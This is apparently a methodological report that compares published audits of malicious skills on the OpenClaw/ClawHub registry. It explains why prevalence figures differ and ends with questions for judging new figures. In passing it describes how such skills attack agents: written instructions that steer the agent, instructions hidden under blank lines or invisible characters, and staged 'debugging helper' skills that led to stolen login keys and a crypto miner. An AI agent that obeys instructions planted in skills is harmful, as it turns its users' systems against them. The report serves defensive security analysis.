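The published lists of malicious skills overlap only partly. Snyk named eight that were still online on 5 February, and four of those names appear on Koi's list. None of the five examples in *ClawdPwned* is on Koi's list, although three of them came from two accounts that Snyk had also identified as malicious. Koi may have missed these skills, or the attackers may have uploaded them after its scan.

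### How large ClawHavoc was

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), posted on 2 February, counted 314 malicious skills from a single ClawHub user, hightower6eu. VirusTotal traced one of that user's skills to two malware files whose hashes match those of files that Koi linked to ClawHavoc. The two companies therefore probably counted many of the same skills, so adding their totals would count those skills twice.

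By 5 February, another security company, Antiy, had tied 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, 677 of them to one account, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. That would be 30% of the 3,984 skills in Snyk's audit and more than twice the 534 that Snyk flagged as critical. It is also more than the 824 malicious skills of all kinds that Koi had found by 16 February. Antiy may have counted several versions of the same skill, or included skills that ClawHub had already deleted.

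Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* repeats the 1,184 figure as a count of skills and adds that people installed them 247,693 times. The install count deserves little trust if it came from ClawHub's own counters, because, as Tencent reports, researchers at Silverfort found in March that anyone could raise a skill's download count without logging in.

### Why submitted files are not a sample of a registry

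Anyone can send a file to VirusTotal, and people are more likely to send files they find suspicious. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, and people submit 90 of the malicious skills and 500 of the harmless ones. VirusTotal would receive 590 skills, about 15% of them malicious, although the rate in the registry is 1%.

ClawHub, as well as worried users, submits skills for checking, so the 35,878 probably mix registry skills with files from elsewhere, in proportions VirusTotal doesn't give. They cannot include the whole registry, because ClawHub had about 68,000 skills by July. VirusTotal (2026) explained in June that its add-on for AI agents automatically uploads compiled programs but never text files or scripts, so the add-on would not upload a SKILL.md file on its own.

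Some submissions were demonstrations. One skill counted as malicious listed Snyk's research team in its author field and told the agent to open the Calculator app, a common way to prove that an attack works without doing damage. Another hid an instruction to steal data but had a placeholder instead of the command.

The submissions are more useful for studying attack methods. VirusTotal found that 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, only written instructions. Of the 6,637, 90 (1.4%) hid those instructions, for example below hundreds of blank lines or in characters that editors do not display. VirusTotal calls this count a minimum, but it suggests that a careful reader of the raw files could see most of the attacks.

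### Why the figures differ so much

In Snyk's audit, 36.8% of skills had at least one issue, 13.4% had a critical one and 1.9% were confirmed as malicious. These figures cover the same skills on the same date, so they differ only because of what was counted. Audits that count broader properties report even higher rates. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* compared what skills declare with what they do and found a mismatch in most of them. Tencent cites an audit called SkillProbe in which over 90% of highly downloaded skills failed a strict security check. The 26.1% that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported also includes careless mistakes, so it can't show that the two registries they studied were more dangerous than ClawHub was when Koi examined it.

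Audit results also depend on the registry and date. According to Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads*, the security company ESET had scanned 60,000 skills by March and found about 600 malicious ones. By May it had scanned nearly 900,000 and found over 3,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. Skills may have become safer, or ESET may have added registries that attackers had largely ignored.

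ClawHub's growth had a similar effect. The 341 malicious skills Koi found would have been 0.5% of the catalogue that Koc and colleagues described at the end of May, so growth alone could explain nearly all of the drop from Koi's 11.9% to the registry's 0.31%.

Registries are harder to compare fairly. Snyk's scanners raised no critical flags on the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, but they flagged 13.4% of the full collection, which came almost entirely from ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that they did not scan the rest of Skills.sh. The difference could therefore reflect the popularity of the skills scanned rather than how well either registry was run.

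The ClawHavoc campaign accounts for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. Without those, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. That is close to the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed and the 0.27% from MalSkills. The agreement is partly luck, because the 0.16% still includes a large campaign by a single attacker, who was behind just over half of the 157 confirmed skills.

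Comparing Koi with Snyk shows the effect of confirmation most clearly. Both studied ClawHub within a few days of each other and had people check their findings, but Koi confirmed 341 malicious skills and Snyk confirmed 76. Snyk's scanner for suspicious downloads flagged more than 400 ClawHub skills, enough to include all of the ClawHavoc campaign. Snyk's reviewers did not have time to check every flag, so the scanner may have found most of the campaign while the reviewers confirmed only part of it. If they had confirmed the same 341 skills as Koi, Snyk's rate of confirmed malicious skills would have been 8.6% instead of 1.9%.

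Reviewers can also wrongly label a skill harmless if they examine only its first step. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes "debugging helper" skills that first tried to open connections inside the local network, which looked like laboratory testing. They then ran scripts that led to the theft of login keys and the installation of a cryptocurrency miner.

Audits using the same detector can report different rates depending on which skills they scan. VirusTotal classified 18.5% of submitted skills as malicious, while its scanners flagged 8% of ClawHub skills at the end of May. VirusTotal's methods may have changed between May and October, so how people choose files to submit may explain only part of the difference.

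Other denominators are unclear. *ClawdPwned* reports that three attack methods occur in 92.4%, 90.5% and 69.6% of malicious skills, but no whole number out of 49 produces any of these percentages. All three would fit a total of 158, for example, so the percentages may be based on individual findings or a wider set of skills.

Tencent's figures have the same problem. Tencent reports that 27,818 skills (74.6%) declared network access, which implies a total of about 37,300, and that the 20 most productive developers published 5,422 skills (12.9%), which implies about 42,000. Neither total matches the 50,000 in the title. If the total were 50,000, the share declaring network access would be 56%.

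### Where "about 20% of ClawHub" comes from

The often-repeated claim that about 20% of ClawHub was malicious probably comes from Bitdefender's *Technical advisory OpenClaw exploitation enterprise networks*, which reports almost 900 malicious skills, or nearly 20% of all packages. Bitdefender based the count on initial scans with its automated AI Skills Checker.

If 900 skills were 20% of the total, ClawHub had about 4,500 skills. That total is plausible for a short period between Koi's two counts, which found 2,857 skills around 1 February and more than 10,700 on 16 February. If the total was closer to 5,000, the rate was 18%.

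The numerator is less certain. Bitdefender's 900 is higher than the 824 that Koi had found by mid-February, when the registry was more than twice as large. Bitdefender's tool may have caught skills that Koi missed, raised false alarms or counted skills that ClawHub had since deleted. Outsiders cannot tell which without a list of the 900. Copying also inflated the count. Bitdefender found that attackers republished skills under slightly different names, and Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* reported that Bitdefender had linked 199 malicious skills to one user.

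The Hackread article covers a related Bitdefender finding that 17% of the skills the company analysed in the first week of February were malicious. SecurityBrief UK noted that Bitdefender did not disclose how many skills it had analysed. Unit 42 repeated the 17% figure but gave the period as the first few weeks after the platform's release, which is longer than the period Bitdefender reported.

Even if all 900 skills were malicious and ClawHub had removed none of them, they would have made up at most 8.4% of the registry by 16 February and 1.3% at the end of May. The 20% figure was at best an automated tool's estimate for a few days in February, and it should not be quoted as the current share.

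### What the auditors gain

Koi sells companies software to control what their employees install, and its report introduced Clawdex, a free tool for checking skills. Snyk used its February post to announce that its free scanner now supported skills and to advertise several paid products. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* recommends the company's own checker, and VirusTotal sells private scanning.

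A company that sells protection benefits from alarming numbers. Its counts can still be accurate, and Koi's is among the best documented because it names every skill. The commercial interest is more visible in which number a company puts first, as when Snyk led with 1,467 although it had a confirmed count of 76.

Registries have an interest in low prevalence figures, and Koc and colleagues work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA. But they state that their dataset does not estimate how common malicious skills are, so quoting 206 of 67,453 as the prevalence of malware on ClawHub goes beyond what they claim.

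### What others can recheck

Koc and colleagues released the most complete public data. Each of the 67,453 skills has a row with its instructions, the registry's verdict and the results of three kinds of scanner. The team removed sensitive content from the files before release, so a new scan of the public copies might not reproduce the original results exactly.

Koi published the names of all 341 skills, along with hashes of the malware and the attackers' server addresses. Others can use this information to recognise the attack, but a name is of limited use once the registry has deleted the skill.

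Snyk's scanner is open source, and the company's February post refers readers to GitHub for the full dataset and methods. Snyk later published a *Technical Report* (2026). Looking up Koi's 341 skill names in Snyk's data would show how many of them Snyk's scanners flagged. Because Koi found its cases independently, that count would measure the scanners' recall better than the 76 skills Snyk used. It would also show whether the gap between the two audits came from unfinished review.

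Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, is open source too. Anyone can run it on current skills, but the results would not describe the registry as it was in April. VirusTotal's October post identifies only selected examples, so readers can check those but cannot recalculate the 18.5%.

### Questions to ask about a new figure

1. What does the number count: automated flags, careless mistakes, powerful capabilities or confirmed malice? Does the headline use the same word as the findings?
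2. What is the total? Dividing the two published numbers takes a few seconds and would have exposed the problem in Tencent's percentages.
3. How did the skills get into the study? A full registry, a list of popular skills and a pile of submitted files can give very different rates.
4. On what date did the auditors collect the skills, and how much has the registry grown since?
5. How many attackers are behind the count, and what is the rate without the largest campaign?
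6. Who confirmed the findings, and what happened to the flags that nobody reviewed?
7. Did anyone read a random sample of the skills that the detector did not flag?
8. Could somebody else check the result, using a list of names, the files or the scanner?
9. What does the publisher sell or operate, and would a different number from the same audit have suited it less well?
10. Is this the original source? If not, did the date, the total or the wording change along the way?
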